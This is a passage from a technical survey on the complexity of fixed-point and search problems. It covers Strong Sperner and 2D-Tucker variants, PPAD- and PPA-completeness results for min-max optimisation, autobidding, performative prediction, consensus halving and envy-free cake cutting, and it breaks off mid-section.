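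## Other labels and boundary conditions, and what they are used for

Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani changed the border and the direction vectors of 2D-Brouwer to prove PPAD-hardness for games on a path. Others have replaced the three colours with signs or arrows, and the square with a triangle or the surface of a cube. Most of the resulting problems are still PPAD-complete. The exception is when the boundary rule requires only that opposite boundary points have opposite labels. That problem is complete for a class that seems to be larger than PPAD.

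### A sign for each coordinate

In Strong Sperner, the label of each grid point has one sign per coordinate, so the planar version has four labels: (+,+), (−,+), (−,−) and (+,−). A plus means the coordinate should increase, and a minus means it should decrease. Labels on the boundary must not point out of the grid, so the first sign is + on the left side and − on the right, and the second is + at the bottom and − at the top. The other sign on each side is free. A solution is a pair of points, at most one step apart in each coordinate, whose labels differ in both signs.

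In a 3 by 3 grid, the rule gives the four corners four different labels. The centre touches all four corners, so whatever label it has, one of the corners has the opposite label.

For larger grids, the winding number gives a proof. The labels go round a circle in the order (+,+), (−,+), (−,−), (+,−), so that opposite labels face each other. If no unit square contained opposite labels, each step along a loop would move at most a quarter of the way round this circle, and the total around each square would be zero, because its corners would have at most two different labels. The totals for the squares add up to the total around the boundary of the grid, which is one full turn, so some square must contain an opposite pair.

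In d dimensions, a solution consists of d nearby points whose labels together include both signs in every coordinate. If a group of neighbouring points contains no solution, all of their labels have the same sign in some coordinate, so their average label is exactly 1 or −1 in that coordinate. The margin is therefore 1 in any dimension, whereas with the direction vectors of coloured grids it shrinks as the dimension grows. The i-th sign also affects only the i-th coordinate, so a reduction to a problem with a separate variable or payoff for each coordinate can handle the coordinates one at a time.

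### Min-max optimisation

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis introduced this problem in 2021, under the name HighD-BiSperner, to study min-max optimisation. In a min-max problem, one player chooses x to make f(x, y) small and another chooses y to make it large. Generative adversarial networks, where one neural network produces fake data and another tries to detect it, are an example. If f is not convex in x or concave in y, the usual goal is an approximate stationary point, where neither player has a feasible direction that improves f by more than ε to first order:

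−∇ₓf(x, y)·(x′ − x) ≤ ε and ∇ᵧf(x, y)·(y′ − y) ≤ ε for all feasible x′ and y′.

With a single player, gradient descent finds such a point in about 1/ε² steps. The natural method for two players, moving x downhill and y uphill at the same time, can cycle.

The 2021 result is that finding a stationary point is PPAD-complete when the constraints are coupled, meaning that the choice of x limits the choice of y. This function shows how signs become a min-max problem:

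f(x, y) = s₁(x)(y₁ − x₁) + … + s_d(x)(y_d − x_d), with |yᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every i.

Here sᵢ(x) is a smooth average of the i-th signs at the grid points near x. Suppose these signs are all +, so that sᵢ(x) = 1. The maximising player then raises yᵢ as far as the constraint allows, to xᵢ + δ. The minimising player responds by raising xᵢ to shrink the difference yᵢ − xᵢ, so x moves in the direction of the sign. At a stationary point, every sᵢ(x) must therefore be close to zero, which requires both signs to appear at nearby grid points in every coordinate.

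The constraint keeps y close to x. This is needed because changing x also changes the averages sᵢ(x), and this side effect is negligible only if all the differences yᵢ − xᵢ are small. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that the 2021 hardness result even covers functions that are concave in y. The problem is easy for such functions when the two players choose independently, at least for moderate ε, so the proof depends on the constraint that couples their choices.

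In most applications, x and y are chosen independently (product constraints), and the complexity of this case remained open for five years. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is PPAD-hard even when x and y each range over a cube. They reduced from Pure-Circuit, whose hardness proof starts from Strong Sperner.

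A reduction from Pure-Circuit cannot give a lower bound on queries, because the whole circuit is given as input, leaving nothing to query. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues solved this by adding an oracle gate. The gate reads N variables and must return the oracle's answer if they are all 0 or 1, but may return anything if any of them is ⊥. In d dimensions, Strong Sperner requires at least 2^(Ω(d)) queries even when each side of the grid has a constant number of points. About d³ gates are enough to encode it, so an oracle circuit with V variables can require 2^(Ω(V^(1/3))) queries.

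The resulting theorem concerns functions f on [0,1]ᵈ × [0,1]ᵈ, where d grows. It shows, without any unproved assumption, that any algorithm that uses only the values and gradients of f needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if ε shrinks only polynomially in d. For fixed d, searching a sufficiently fine grid takes a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε.

In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (June 2026), Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness even for quadratic polynomials in which no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. This also gave the first PPAD-hardness results for polymatrix games between two teams with opposite interests.

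Less is known in low dimensions. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) shows that the two-dimensional problem is CLS-hard. This is a weaker result than PPAD-hardness, because CLS is the intersection of PPAD and PLS, the class of search problems that always have a solution because a local search must eventually stop.

### Bidding software

An October 2026 paper on advertising auctions, *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*, also uses Pure-Circuit in its proof. Each bidder has several items to advertise in an online shop. Software chooses one multiplier per bidder and bids that multiple of each item's value. The shop ranks all items by bid, and each item's price is the next-highest bid from a different bidder. In an equilibrium, every bidder stays within a budget or meets a required return on spending, and no bidder could raise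 their multiplier without breaking that limit.

A parameter γ sets how far the second condition may be violated, and γ = 1 removes the condition entirely. Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant γ strictly between 0 and 1. This is true even if the shop displays all items and every position gets the same number of clicks, in which case the order of the items affects only what the bidders pay.

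All gates in the reduction share one ranking, so an item belonging to one gate can set a price in an unrelated gate. To limit this interference, the proof gives a bidder a block of k identical items. These items cannot set one another's prices, so a rival bid just below the block sets the price of all k. If k = 50 and the rival bid rises by 0.1, the block's bidder pays 5 more, which is enough to outweigh small disturbances from other gates.

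For this to work at every constant γ, k must not grow with the circuit. Hansen, Li and Nie therefore returned to the original hardness proof for Pure-Circuit and showed that its gates can be listed in an order where every forward connection spans a constant number of gates, though backward connections may have any length. This limits how widely the values of one bidder's items can vary.

### Triangles inside convex sets

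In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. For example, people may change their behaviour in response to a credit-scoring model. A model is stable if it minimises the expected loss on the data that result from its own deployment, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

Repeated retraining reaches a stable point if ρ is below 1, where ρ is the ratio of how strongly deployment shifts the data to how sharply the loss function curves. At ρ = 1, retraining can fail. For example, if deploying the number x moves all the data to −x and the loss is the squared distance to the data, retraining alternates between x and −x forever, although 0 is stable.

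Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, showed that another algorithm still finds an approximately stable point in polynomial time at ρ = 1, but that the problem becomes PPAD-hard when ρ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to ε. Their main hardness result is for models whose parameters range over a cube, and they prove it by reducing from a high-dimensional problem related to polymatrix games. In machine learning, people often limit the length of the parameter vector instead, so the parameters range over a ball. For general convex sets, the paper gives a reduction from the planar Sperner problem.

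If deploying x moves the data to x + tF(x), for a small t > 0, then retraining moves x in the direction F(x) as far as the domain allows. A point is stable if retraining leaves it in place. A smaller t brings ρ closer to 1 but requires finer accuracy.

The construction of F has four steps:

1. Place an equilateral triangle with sides of length √3 in the domain, and put the Sperner grid on it. (The domain must contain a disc, which one can rescale to radius 1.)
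2. Surround the original colouring with a border of constant width, as in the proof for path games, so that points close to a side have that side's colour. Points outside the triangle get the colour of the nearest side.
3. Let each colour stand for the unit vector that points inwards from its side. The three vectors are (0, 1), (√3/2, −1/2) and (−√3/2, −1/2), which add up to zero.
4. Let F(x) be the average of the vectors at 16 sample points near x, of which at most two are poorly positioned.

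Suppose the colour of the bottom side is missing from the well-positioned samples. The other two vectors both have second coordinate −1/2, so every weighted average of them does too. Even if the two bad samples push upwards, the second coordinate of F(x) is at most −(14/32 − 2/16) = −0.3125, so F pushes x towards the bottom side.

Because of the border, x is at least 1/16 away from that side, and moving there gains about 0.02 in the direction of F. Therefore x is not a solution. The same argument applies to the other two colours, so every solution has all three colours nearby.

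Like the map for path games, F can change exponentially fast. Dividing F by 2ⁿ makes it change slowly, but the allowed error must shrink by the same factor, so the result for general convex sets needs exponentially small errors.

### Arrows on a cube

By the hairy ball theorem, if every point on a sphere has an arrow lying flat against the surface, and the arrows vary continuously, at least one arrow has length zero. Goldberg and Hollender proved in *The Hairy Ball Problem is PPAD-Complete* that finding a point where the arrow is almost zero is PPAD-complete when a piecewise-linear circuit describes the arrows.

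One planar source problem has a grid of squares, each with an arrow pointing up, down, left or right. The arrows along the boundary point inwards. A solution is a pair of squares that touch, possibly only at a corner, and have opposite arrows. Rotating each arrow by 45 degrees turns it into a Strong Sperner label, so the two problems differ only in their boundary rules.

The hardness proof adapts the coloured strips of Chen and Deng. Here is a path that runs from left to right:

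```
 ↓  ↓  ↓  ↓  ↓  ↓  ↓
 ↓  →  →  →  →  →  ↓
 ↓  ↑  ↑  ↑  ↑  ↑  ↓
 ↓  ↑  ↑  ↑  ↑  ↑  ↓
 ↓  ←  ←  ←  ←  ←  ↓
 ↓  ↓  ↓  ↓  ↓  ↓  ↓
```

The rows of right and left arrows separate the up arrows from the background, and the up arrows separate those two rows from each other. Opposite arrows meet only at the ends of the path.

To move from the plane to a closed surface, Goldberg and Hollender use a cube whose six faces are grids of arrows. Besides opposite neighbours, three arrows that all point towards a corner of the cube, or all away from it, also count as a solution. The reduction fills the cube as follows:

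- The top face contains the planar instance, with its boundary arrows pointing inwards.
- The bottom face contains the same instance with every arrow reversed, so its boundary arrows point outwards.
- The arrows on the four side faces all point towards the top.

The arrows flow out of the bottom face, up the sides and into the top face without conflicting, so every solution is on the top or bottom face and gives a solution of the planar instance. Averaging over sample points then turns the arrows on the cube into a continuous field on the sphere.

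Showing that the problem is in PPAD is harder. Unfolding the sphere onto a plane produces a region where the arrows make two full turns around the boundary instead of one. The walk through doors then has two entrances, which gives an End-of-Line graph with two known starts. Another endpoint must exist, but an End-of-Line algorithm given only one of the starts might return the other known start.

Goldberg and Hollender get around this by moving two tokens forward together from known starts. When one token reaches the end of its path before the other, it moves back to its start while the other stays in place, and then both move forward again. The process stops only when both tokens reach an end at the same time. If the paths have two and three edges, this happens after six joint forward steps.

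Each pair of token positions is a vertex of a new graph, whose one known start is the pair of known starts in the old graph. Every other endpoint of the new graph contains at least one unknown endpoint of the old one. The method works for any polynomial number of known starts. The same paper uses it for doughnut-like surfaces with g ≥ 2 holes, where the reduction produces 2(g − 1) known starts.

### Opposite points with opposite labels

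2D-Tucker uses the labels 1, 2, −1 and −2 on a square grid. The boundary labels are antipodal, meaning that if a boundary point has label ℓ, the point opposite it through the centre has label −ℓ. A solution is a pair of neighbours, possibly diagonal, with labels ℓ and −ℓ. If 1, 2, −1 and −2 stand for (+,+), (−,+), (−,−) and (+,−), the solution condition is the same as in Strong Sperner.

If two neighbours on the boundary have opposite labels, they are a solution. Otherwise, the labels make an odd, and therefore nonzero, number of full turns around the boundary, so there is a solution inside. Between a boundary point and the opposite one, the label changes from ℓ to −ℓ, which takes an odd number of half turns. The second half of the boundary repeats the same changes, because negating two labels does not alter the step between them. Together, the two halves make an odd number of full turns.

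| Problem | Boundary rule | Full turns around the boundary | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Sperner in the plane | the sign for leaving the grid points inwards | 1 | PPAD-complete |
| Four arrows | every arrow points inwards | 1 | PPAD-complete |
| 2D-Tucker | opposite points have opposite labels | any odd number | PPA-complete |

The last entry in the table corrects an earlier result. Pálvölgyi's *2D-TUCKER is PPAD-complete* (2009) reduced End-of-Line to 2D-Tucker with strips like those of Chen and Deng, including the reconnection at crossings. This correctly proved that 2D-Tucker is PPAD-hard, but the claim of completeness relied on Papadimitriou's 1994 statement that the problem is in PPAD. Aisenberg, Bonet and Buss found that this statement was wrong in *2-D Tucker is PPA complete* (2019).

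PPA is the undirected counterpart of PPAD. The input to its defining problem, Leaf, is a circuit describing a huge undirected graph in which every vertex has at most two neighbours, along with one leaf, a vertex with exactly one neighbour. The task is to find another leaf. PPA contains all total search problems that reduce to Leaf. It includes PPAD, because one can ignore the directions of the edges in End-of-Line. It also contains integer factoring, if the reduction may use randomness.

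If two starts are known in a directed graph, there must be another endpoint, since a path cannot have two starts. Without directions, two known leaves may be the two ends of the same path, so there need not be another leaf. In the black-box model, PPA is strictly larger than PPAD. For problems described by circuits, nobody has proved that the classes differ, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP.

### Where the direction disappears

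Aisenberg and colleagues reduce Leaf to 2D-Tucker with wires on a background of 1s. Each wire has a core of −1s, with 2s on the left and −2s on the right in the direction of travel. Each vertex of the graph has an outbound wire end and an inbound one. The graph's edges are undirected, so the construction sometimes has to connect two outbound ends. If the wires met head to head inside the grid, the 2s of one would touch the −2s of the other and create a false solution.

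Such a wire therefore runs to the right side of the grid and continues from the opposite point on the left side, which otherwise consists of −1s. From top to bottom, the boundary labels are:

```
 right side                     1    2   −1   −2    1
 opposite points, left side    −1    2    1   −2   −1
```

On the left, the −1s at the lower end can turn inward and become the core of a new wire. This wire has the −2s above it and 2s below. A wire heading right has 2s above its core and −2s below, so the new one heads left, out of the grid. Both pieces therefore head towards the boundary, and the construction connects two outbound ends. Its mirror image connects two inbound ends.

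The boundary labels around such a connection go once through all four values, and so do the labels on the opposite side. Each connection therefore adds two full turns to the total or removes two. There may be exponentially many connections, so it is easy to show only that the total is odd.

The error in the 1994 argument also concerns the boundary. The standard proof of Tucker's lemma also follows a path, which jumps to the opposite side when it reaches the boundary. The path's steps can be given consistent directions inside the disc, but not at these jumps. Goldberg and Hollender note that their four-arrow problem is formally a case of 2D-Tucker, because its boundary is antipodal. The problem is still in PPAD because each side has a single label apart from the corners, so wires cannot cross the boundary.

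### Sperner's problem on the Möbius band

A Möbius band is a rectangular strip with its short ends glued together after a half twist. Someone who walks once around it comes back with left and right exchanged. In *Understanding PPA-Completeness* (2016), Deng, Edmonds and colleagues proved that Sperner's problem is PPA-complete on this surface, with the same three colours and triangles as in the plane.

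The band has one continuous edge, and the boundary rule puts exactly one door between colours 1 and 2 on it. A walk that enters there must end in a three-coloured triangle, as in the plane. But the doors can no longer be one-way, because colour 1 moves from the walker's left to the right at the glued line, which makes any direction rule based on the colours inconsistent there. Clockwise and anticlockwise also can't be defined consistently across the band, so the triangles can't be counted with signs. Counting them without signs still shows that the number of three-coloured triangles is odd.

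The hardness proof also uses the twist. Deng, Feng and colleagues (2015), in an earlier version with the same title, give each vertex of the Leaf graph a short tube with an upper and a lower end. They connect an upper end to a lower one by an ordinary route in the strip. They connect two ends of the same kind by a route across the glued line, where the route's direction is reversed. In Tucker's problem, the antipodal boundary serves the same purpose as this twist, so a flat square is enough.

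### Consensus halving

In consensus halving, n people value the parts of an interval differently. The task is to make at most n cuts and label each piece + or − so that, for every person, the total value of the + pieces is within ε of the total value of the − pieces. Unlike in dividing a cake among n people, everyone has to agree about the same two shares.

A point (x₀, …, xₙ) with |x₀| + … + |xₙ| = 1 describes such a division. The absolute values are the lengths of the pieces from left to right, and the signs are their labels. For example, (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) means cuts at 0.5 and 0.8, with the labels +, − and +. Let Dᵢ(x) be the value to person i of the + pieces minus the value to person i of the − pieces. Changing x to −x keeps the cuts and exchanges the two shares, so Dᵢ(−x) = −Dᵢ(x).

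With two people, the points with x₀ ≥ 0 form a surface that can be flattened into a square, with x₀ = 0 on the boundary. Each point is labelled 1 or 2 according to which person sees the larger difference between the shares, and the label takes the sign of that difference. Opposite boundary points describe the same cuts with the shares exchanged, so they have opposite labels, which makes this an instance of 2D-Tucker. If two neighbouring points on a fine grid have the labels 1 and −1, person 1's difference changes sign between them, so it is close to zero. Person 2's difference is no larger, so both people see an almost equal division.

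The same argument in higher dimensions puts consensus halving for n people in PPA. Filos-Ratsikas and Goldberg proved in 2018 that it is PPA-complete. Aisenberg and colleagues report that Filos-Ratsikas and Goldberg later used the theorem about 2D-Tucker to extend this result to dividing a necklace fairly between two thieves and to a discrete version of halving several sets of points with one cut.

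Consensus halving is PPA-complete, so if it were in PPAD, the two classes would be equal. A reduction from 2D-Brouwer can show that consensus halving is PPAD-hard, but a proof that it is PPA-hard must reduce from a problem whose underlying graph is undirected, such as Leaf or 2D-Tucker.

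## Cake cutting with general preferences

In consensus halving, the goal is to find two shares that everyone considers equal. In envy-free cake cutting, each person receives a share and nobody prefers someone else's, though people may disagree about what the shares are worth. With three people, finding such a division is a colouring problem in the plane, so 2D-Brouwer is a natural problem to reduce from in hardness proofs.

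The cake is the interval [0,1], which may stand for a strip of land or a day's use of a machine. In the connected version of the problem, n agents make n − 1 cuts, and each agent gets one interval. Agent i values the piece from a to b at vᵢ(a, b), a number between 0 and 1, and an empty piece is worth 0. After rescaling, moving one end of a piece by a distance d must change its value by at most d. A division that gives each agent i the piece Aᵢ is envy-free if vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for all i and j, and ε-envy-free if vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) − ε for all i and j.

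A valuation is monotone if enlarging a piece never makes it less valuable. People who have to mow their own share of a lawn may have non-monotone valuations, because they want some grass but not too much.

Two agents can divide a cake by cut-and-choose, where one agent cuts it into two pieces it values equally and the other picks a piece. Binary search finds an approximately equal cut with about log(1/ε) questions. For three or more agents, Stromquist proved that no procedure can always find an exactly envy-free connected division by asking finitely many questions about the values of pieces, so research on algorithms concentrates on finding ε-envy-free divisions.

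### Favourite pieces as colours

Two cuts produce three pieces, whose lengths add up to 1, so the possible divisions form a triangle. At each corner, one piece is the whole cake, and along each side, one piece is empty.

Suppose first that the three agents have the same preferences. We place a fine triangular grid on the triangle and colour each grid point 0, 1 or 2 if the agents' favourite piece is the left, middle or right one, respectively. On each side of the triangle one piece is empty, and since no agent prefers an empty piece, that piece's colour does not appear on that side. This is the boundary rule of Sperner's lemma, so some small triangle has all three colours. Its corners are three almost identical divisions, each with a different favourite piece, so the pieces have almost equal values and the agents can take them in any order.

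Forest Simmons found a method for handling agents with different preferences, and Francis Su later published it. The method assigns each grid point to an agent, its owner, and colours the point by the owner's favourite piece. In *On the Complexity of Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, Deng, Qi and Saberi (2009) assign the point with piece lengths x₀/N, x₁/N and x₂/N to agent (x₁ − x₂) mod 3. Moving to a neighbouring grid point shifts a length of 1/N from one piece to another, which always changes this remainder, so the corners of every small triangle have three different owners.

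For N = 10, the divisions (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4) form a small triangle whose corners belong to agents 0, 1 and 2 respectively. If agent 0 prefers the left piece at the first division, agent 1 the right piece at the second and agent 2 the middle piece at the third, the triangle has three colours. If the agents receive these pieces at any one of the three divisions, no agent's envy exceeds 4/N, because each cut moves by at most 1/N between the corners and the value of a piece therefore changes by at most 2/N.

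If small circuits compute the valuations, a small circuit computes the colours, so the problem reduces to 2D-Sperner and belongs to PPAD. The argument extends to more agents with higher-dimensional simplices. Su subdivides these simplices by a method that produces long, thin cells and converges slowly. Deng and colleagues use a more regular subdivision, due to Harold Kuhn.

### Colours as favourite pieces

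To prove hardness, Deng and colleagues reverse the translation and turn a 2D-Brouwer colouring into the preferences of three identical agents. Let M = 2ⁿ − 1 be the largest coordinate in the grid. The point (x, y) becomes the division in which

- the left piece has length y/2M,
- the right piece has length x/2M,
- the middle piece is the rest.

The left cut is therefore at y/2M and the right cut at 1 − x/2M. With these cuts, all agents prefer the left piece if the point has colour 0, the middle piece if it has colour 1, and the right piece if it has colour 2.

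The boundary rule fits this translation except at the corner (0,0). On the bottom side of the grid the left piece is empty, and colour 2 makes the right piece the favourite. On the left side the right piece is empty, and colour 1 makes the middle piece the favourite. At (0,0) the middle piece is the whole cake, so the colour has to change from 2 to 1. This does not affect the solutions, because the only square containing that corner already has colours 1 and 2 at two of its other corners.

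The grid covers only the divisions whose outer pieces are each at most half the cake. In the rest of the triangle the agents prefer the left piece, or the right piece if the left one is empty. Here is the whole triangle for the 4 by 4 grid whose interior points all have colour 2. The height of a point is the length of the left piece in sixths, and its distance from the left edge is the length of the right piece:

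```
 0
 0  0
 0  0  0
 1  0  0  0
 1  2  2  0  0
 1  2  2  0  0  0
 1  2  2  2  2  2  2
```

The added points create no new three-coloured square, since they continue the 0s and the bottom row of 2s. The only solution is still the upper-left square of the original grid. Three of its corners are these divisions:

| Grid point | Left | Middle | Right | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,3) | 3/6 | 3/6 | 0 | middle |
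| (1,2) | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | right |
| (1,3) | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | left |

Deng and colleagues define an approximate solution as a set of neighbouring divisions like these, where the agents have three different favourites. Reversing the translation then gives a three-coloured square directly.

The same reduction works with numerical values. Each point in a small triangle is a weighted average of the triangle's three corners. Let wⱼ be the total weight on corners of colour j, and let piece j be worth 0.9wⱼ plus 0.1 times its length. If colour j is missing from the triangle, piece j is worth at most 0.1, while one of the other two pieces is worth at least 0.45. Whoever receives piece j has envy of at least 0.35, so any division with less envy must lie in a three-coloured triangle. These values can change by almost 1 over a single grid step, so rescaling them to change gradually makes the permitted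 envy exponentially small.

Finding an approximately envy-free division for three agents is therefore PPAD-complete in this model. Deng and colleagues also show that, in the query model, the number of queries must grow in proportion to 1/εⁿ⁻² for any fixed number n ≥ 3 of agents, which is 1/ε for three agents.

### Asking for less

In these hard instances, every agent must be satisfied, and each must receive a single piece. *Hardness of Approximate Sperner and Applications to Envy-Free Cake Cutting* keeps the general preferences but relaxes each requirement in turn. For any constant number of agents, it is PPAD-complete to find a division in which only three of them have almost no envy. With three agents, the problem stays PPAD-complete even if each may receive several separate pieces, for any constant number of cuts. The problem is hard only if the number of cuts is limited, because otherwise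 one could cut the cake into tiny pieces and hand them out at random.

The proof shows that in a Sperner colouring with many colours, finding even three colours close together is hard, although binary search easily finds two. It starts with a line with two colours, then adds one dimension and one new colour at a time. Wherever two old colours meet, the construction inserts a shrunken copy of Chen and Deng's planar instance, so the new colour can meet both of them only at a solution of that instance.

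Empty pieces complicate this. Cuts at 0.1 and 0.1 produce the same non-empty pieces as cuts at 0.1 and 1, so the agents' preferences must be the same for both. If every agent has to be satisfied, no solution has an empty piece, but an agent whose envy doesn't matter can receive one. The colouring therefore has to be consistent across different parts of the boundary, although the copies inserted there would naturally have different sizes.

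### When a piece has its own value

The preferences in both proofs are unusually general, because the value of a piece may depend on where the other cuts are. A valuation v(a, b) depends only on the two ends of the piece, and some planar colourings then become impossible. Suppose the four interior points of a 4 by 4 grid have these colours:

```
 2  0
 0  2
```

Let L₁ and L₂ be the values of the left piece when its length is 1/6 and 2/6, and let R₁ and R₂ be the values of the right piece at the same lengths. The lower-left point requires L₁ > R₁, the upper-left point R₁ > L₂, the upper-right point L₂ > R₂, and the lower-right point R₂ > L₁. Together these give L₁ > R₁ > L₂ > R₂ > L₁, which is impossible. The contradiction arises because the left and right pieces each depend on only one coordinate of the grid point. The construction of Deng and colleagues therefore cannot work for valuations.

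Hollender and Rubinstein (2023), in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents*, avoided this obstacle for four agents and proved PPAD-completeness when all four have the same non-monotone valuation. They reduce from End-of-Line rather than 2D-Brouwer. They draw the End-of-Line graph on a planar grid and handle crossings much as Chen and Deng do, but they label the points with two signs, as in Strong Sperner. Opposite labels meet only at the ends of paths.

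Four agents need three cuts, ℓ, m and r. Near the quarter points of the cake, the pieces have the following values, where γ is a tiny constant and a correction needed only for agents with different valuations is left out:

| Piece | Value |
|---|---|
| from 0 to ℓ | ℓ |
| from ℓ to m | ℓ + γ × (first sign at the grid point for (ℓ, m)) |
| from m to r | 1 − r + γ × (second sign at the grid point for (1 − r, m)) |
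| from r to 1 | 1 − r |

Elsewhere, a piece's value is its length. The outer pieces must have nearly equal values, so 1 − r is close to ℓ, and the two signs belong to almost the same grid point. The third cut thus repeats the first coordinate, which lets the values of both middle pieces depend on both coordinates.

If a grid square contains no opposite labels, one of the signs is the same at all four corners. If the first sign is + at every corner, everyone values the second piece more than the first by γ, so nobody accepts the first piece. If it is − at every corner, nobody accepts the second. The second sign rules out one of the last two pieces in the same way. An approximately envy-free division must therefore lie in a square with opposite labels, which reveals an end of a path.

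This valuation is not monotone, because moving ℓ to the right shrinks the second piece but generally raises its value. Hollender and Rubinstein also show how to add an agent to any instance, so the problem is PPAD-complete for any number of agents from four up. When the four agents have different valuations and each knows only their own, they must exchange a number of bits polynomial in 1/ε, however much computation each can do.

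### Three agents and two crossing curves

With three agents, there is no spare cut to repeat a coordinate. *On Cutting Cakes and Crossing Curves* (Hollender, Maystre and Risse, 2026) instead uses the Jordan Curve problem, with each cut controlling a separate curve. In this problem, a red curve runs from the lower-left corner of a square to the upper-right, and a blue curve runs from the upper-left to the lower-right. The curves must cross, and the task is to find a crossing. In the discrete version, two circuits give the curves' positions at each moment on an exponentially large grid. Adler, Daskalakis and Demaine introduced the problem in 2016 and proved that it is in PPAD.

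Let the left cut s be a time on the red curve, which is then at (R₁(s), R₂(s)), and let the right cut t be a time on the blue curve, which is then at (B₁(t), B₂(t)). All three agents use the same valuation:

- the left piece is worth R₁(s) + R₂(s);
- the middle piece is worth R₁(s) + B₂(t);
- the right piece is worth B₁(t) + B₂(t).

The value of a piece depends only on its endpoints. In an approximately envy-free division, the three pieces have almost equal values. Comparing the left and middle pieces gives R₂(s) ≈ B₂(t), and comparing the middle and right pieces gives R₁(s) ≈ B₁(t), so the curves meet.

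The cuts also have to stay where these formulas apply. Hollender and colleagues extend the curves with the straight lines (1/2 − s, 2s − 1/2) and (3/2 − 2t, t − 1/2), which make the three values equal to the lengths s, t − s and 1 − t. The lines cross at s = 1/3 and t = 2/3. Around that point the proof inserts a copy of the original curves at a thousandth of their size, and the exact solution remains hidden in this copy. The value of every piece stays within 0.016 of its length, which forces the cuts to lie within 0.023 of 1/3 and 2/3.

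This shows that the cake problem is at least as hard as the Jordan Curve problem, which Hollender and colleagues prove hard for UEOPL ("Unique End of Potential Line"). UEOPL is the subclass of PPAD that contains the hard instances from cryptography. In the problem that defines UEOPL, the vertices lie in numbered columns, and every edge leads to the next column. One path starts at a known vertex in the first column. A solution is the end of a path, the start of another path, or two vertices in the same column that both lie on paths. If there is only one path, its end is the only solution.

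To turn such a graph into curves, the proof keeps the red curve mostly on one horizontal line and the blue curve on a lower one. The red curve starts at the bottom, so it has to cross the blue line. The blue curve avoids it with a detour, but this detour crosses the red line elsewhere, so the red curve has to make a detour there. Each detour belongs to a vertex on the path, and the curves meet where the path ends because there is no detour there. Detours from different paths could also cross, but only if two vertices on paths share a column. Such a pair counts as a solution in UEOPL but not in End-of-Line, so the proof does not give PPAD-hardness.

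The class also includes problems for which decades of research have found no polynomial-time algorithm, such as simple stochastic games, in which two players and chance move a token around a graph. The exact complexity of the Jordan Curve problem and of cake cutting for three agents with non-monotone valuations is still unknown. Hollender and colleagues suggest that these two problems may not be complete for any existing class.

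### Monotone valuations and the remaining objection

With few agents, monotone valuations make the problem easy. For three agents, Deng and colleagues use the halving method for planar colourings, but they don't read every colour along each dividing line through the triangle. If the left cut stays fixed and the right cut moves right, the left piece keeps its value, the middle piece gains value and the right piece loses it. Each agent's favourite piece therefore changes at most twice, from right to left to middle. Binary search finds these changes, and about log²(1/ε) queries are enough in total.

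For four agents, Hollender and Rubinstein start with four pieces that agent 1 values equally. They show that the cuts can move continuously from there to an envy-free division while α, the value of agent 1's favourite pieces, keeps rising. A fast search can tell whether a suitable division exists for a given α, so the algorithm can find an envy-free division by binary search on α instead of following the path step by step. In a UEOPL instance, by contrast, one can read the column number of any vertex but has no quick way to find the path's vertex in a given column. Mackenzie and Suzuki extended the polynomial-time result to five agents in November 2026.

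| Agents | Monotone valuations | Non-monotone valuations | Preferences over whole divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 3 | polynomial time | UEOPL-hard, in PPAD | PPAD-complete |
| 4 | polynomial time | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| 5 | polynomial time | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

In the standard model of cake cutting, valuations are additive: the value of a piece is the sum of the values of its parts. Such valuations are monotone, and they seemed poorly suited to encoding a planar map. In *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations*, Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026) say the main difficulty is that an additive value cannot depend on how the rest of the cake is divided. Moving a cut takes value from one piece and adds the same amount to its neighbour, so additive valuations cannot produce the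 signs and curves used in the proofs for non-monotone agents.

Those proofs also rely on identical agents. If identical agents have an additive valuation, they are easy to satisfy, because binary search finds cuts that make all the pieces equally valuable. A hardness proof for additive agents therefore has to use differences between them and decode every possible assignment of pieces to agents. Kawase and colleagues found such a proof in autumn 2026, as did Mackenzie and Suzuki.

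## Cake cutting with additive valuations

An additive valuation comes from a density on the cake, and a piece is worth the area under the density between its ends. If F(t) is the value of everything to the left of t, the piece from a to b is worth F(b) − F(a), and the whole cake is worth 1 after rescaling. F is continuous and never decreases, but can otherwise have any shape.

When a cut moves, it shifts value between the two pieces next to it. The amount can depend in a complicated way on the position of that cut, but not on any other cut, whereas the colour of a grid point depends on two coordinates. The proofs of autumn 2026 use the lengths of the pieces, which always add up to the length of the cake, to combine information from several cuts. If some pieces become shorter, the cuts to their right move left.

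Before then, the hardness results for additive agents concerned deciding whether an envy-free division exists under extra constraints. Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong (2019), in *Contiguous Cake Cutting*, proved that this is NP-hard if a certain agent must get the leftmost piece, if the order of the agents is fixed, or if one cut must fall at a given point. Such constraints can rule out every envy-free division, so Megiddo's argument does not apply. The paper also gives a fast algorithm that keeps everyone's envy to at most 1/3. A knife moves from left to right and stops whenever a remaining agent values the current piece at 1/3, and that agent takes the piece.

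### Forcing equal prices

In October 2026, Kawase and colleagues proved that the unconstrained problem is PPAD-complete. They divide a long cake into N equal slots, one per agent, and arrange the slots in a cycle whose order differs from their order on the cake. In a simplified version of the construction, an agent's density is 1 except on two short stretches, in the middle of the agent's own slot and in the middle of the next slot on the cycle. Each stretch adds a bonus of 3.

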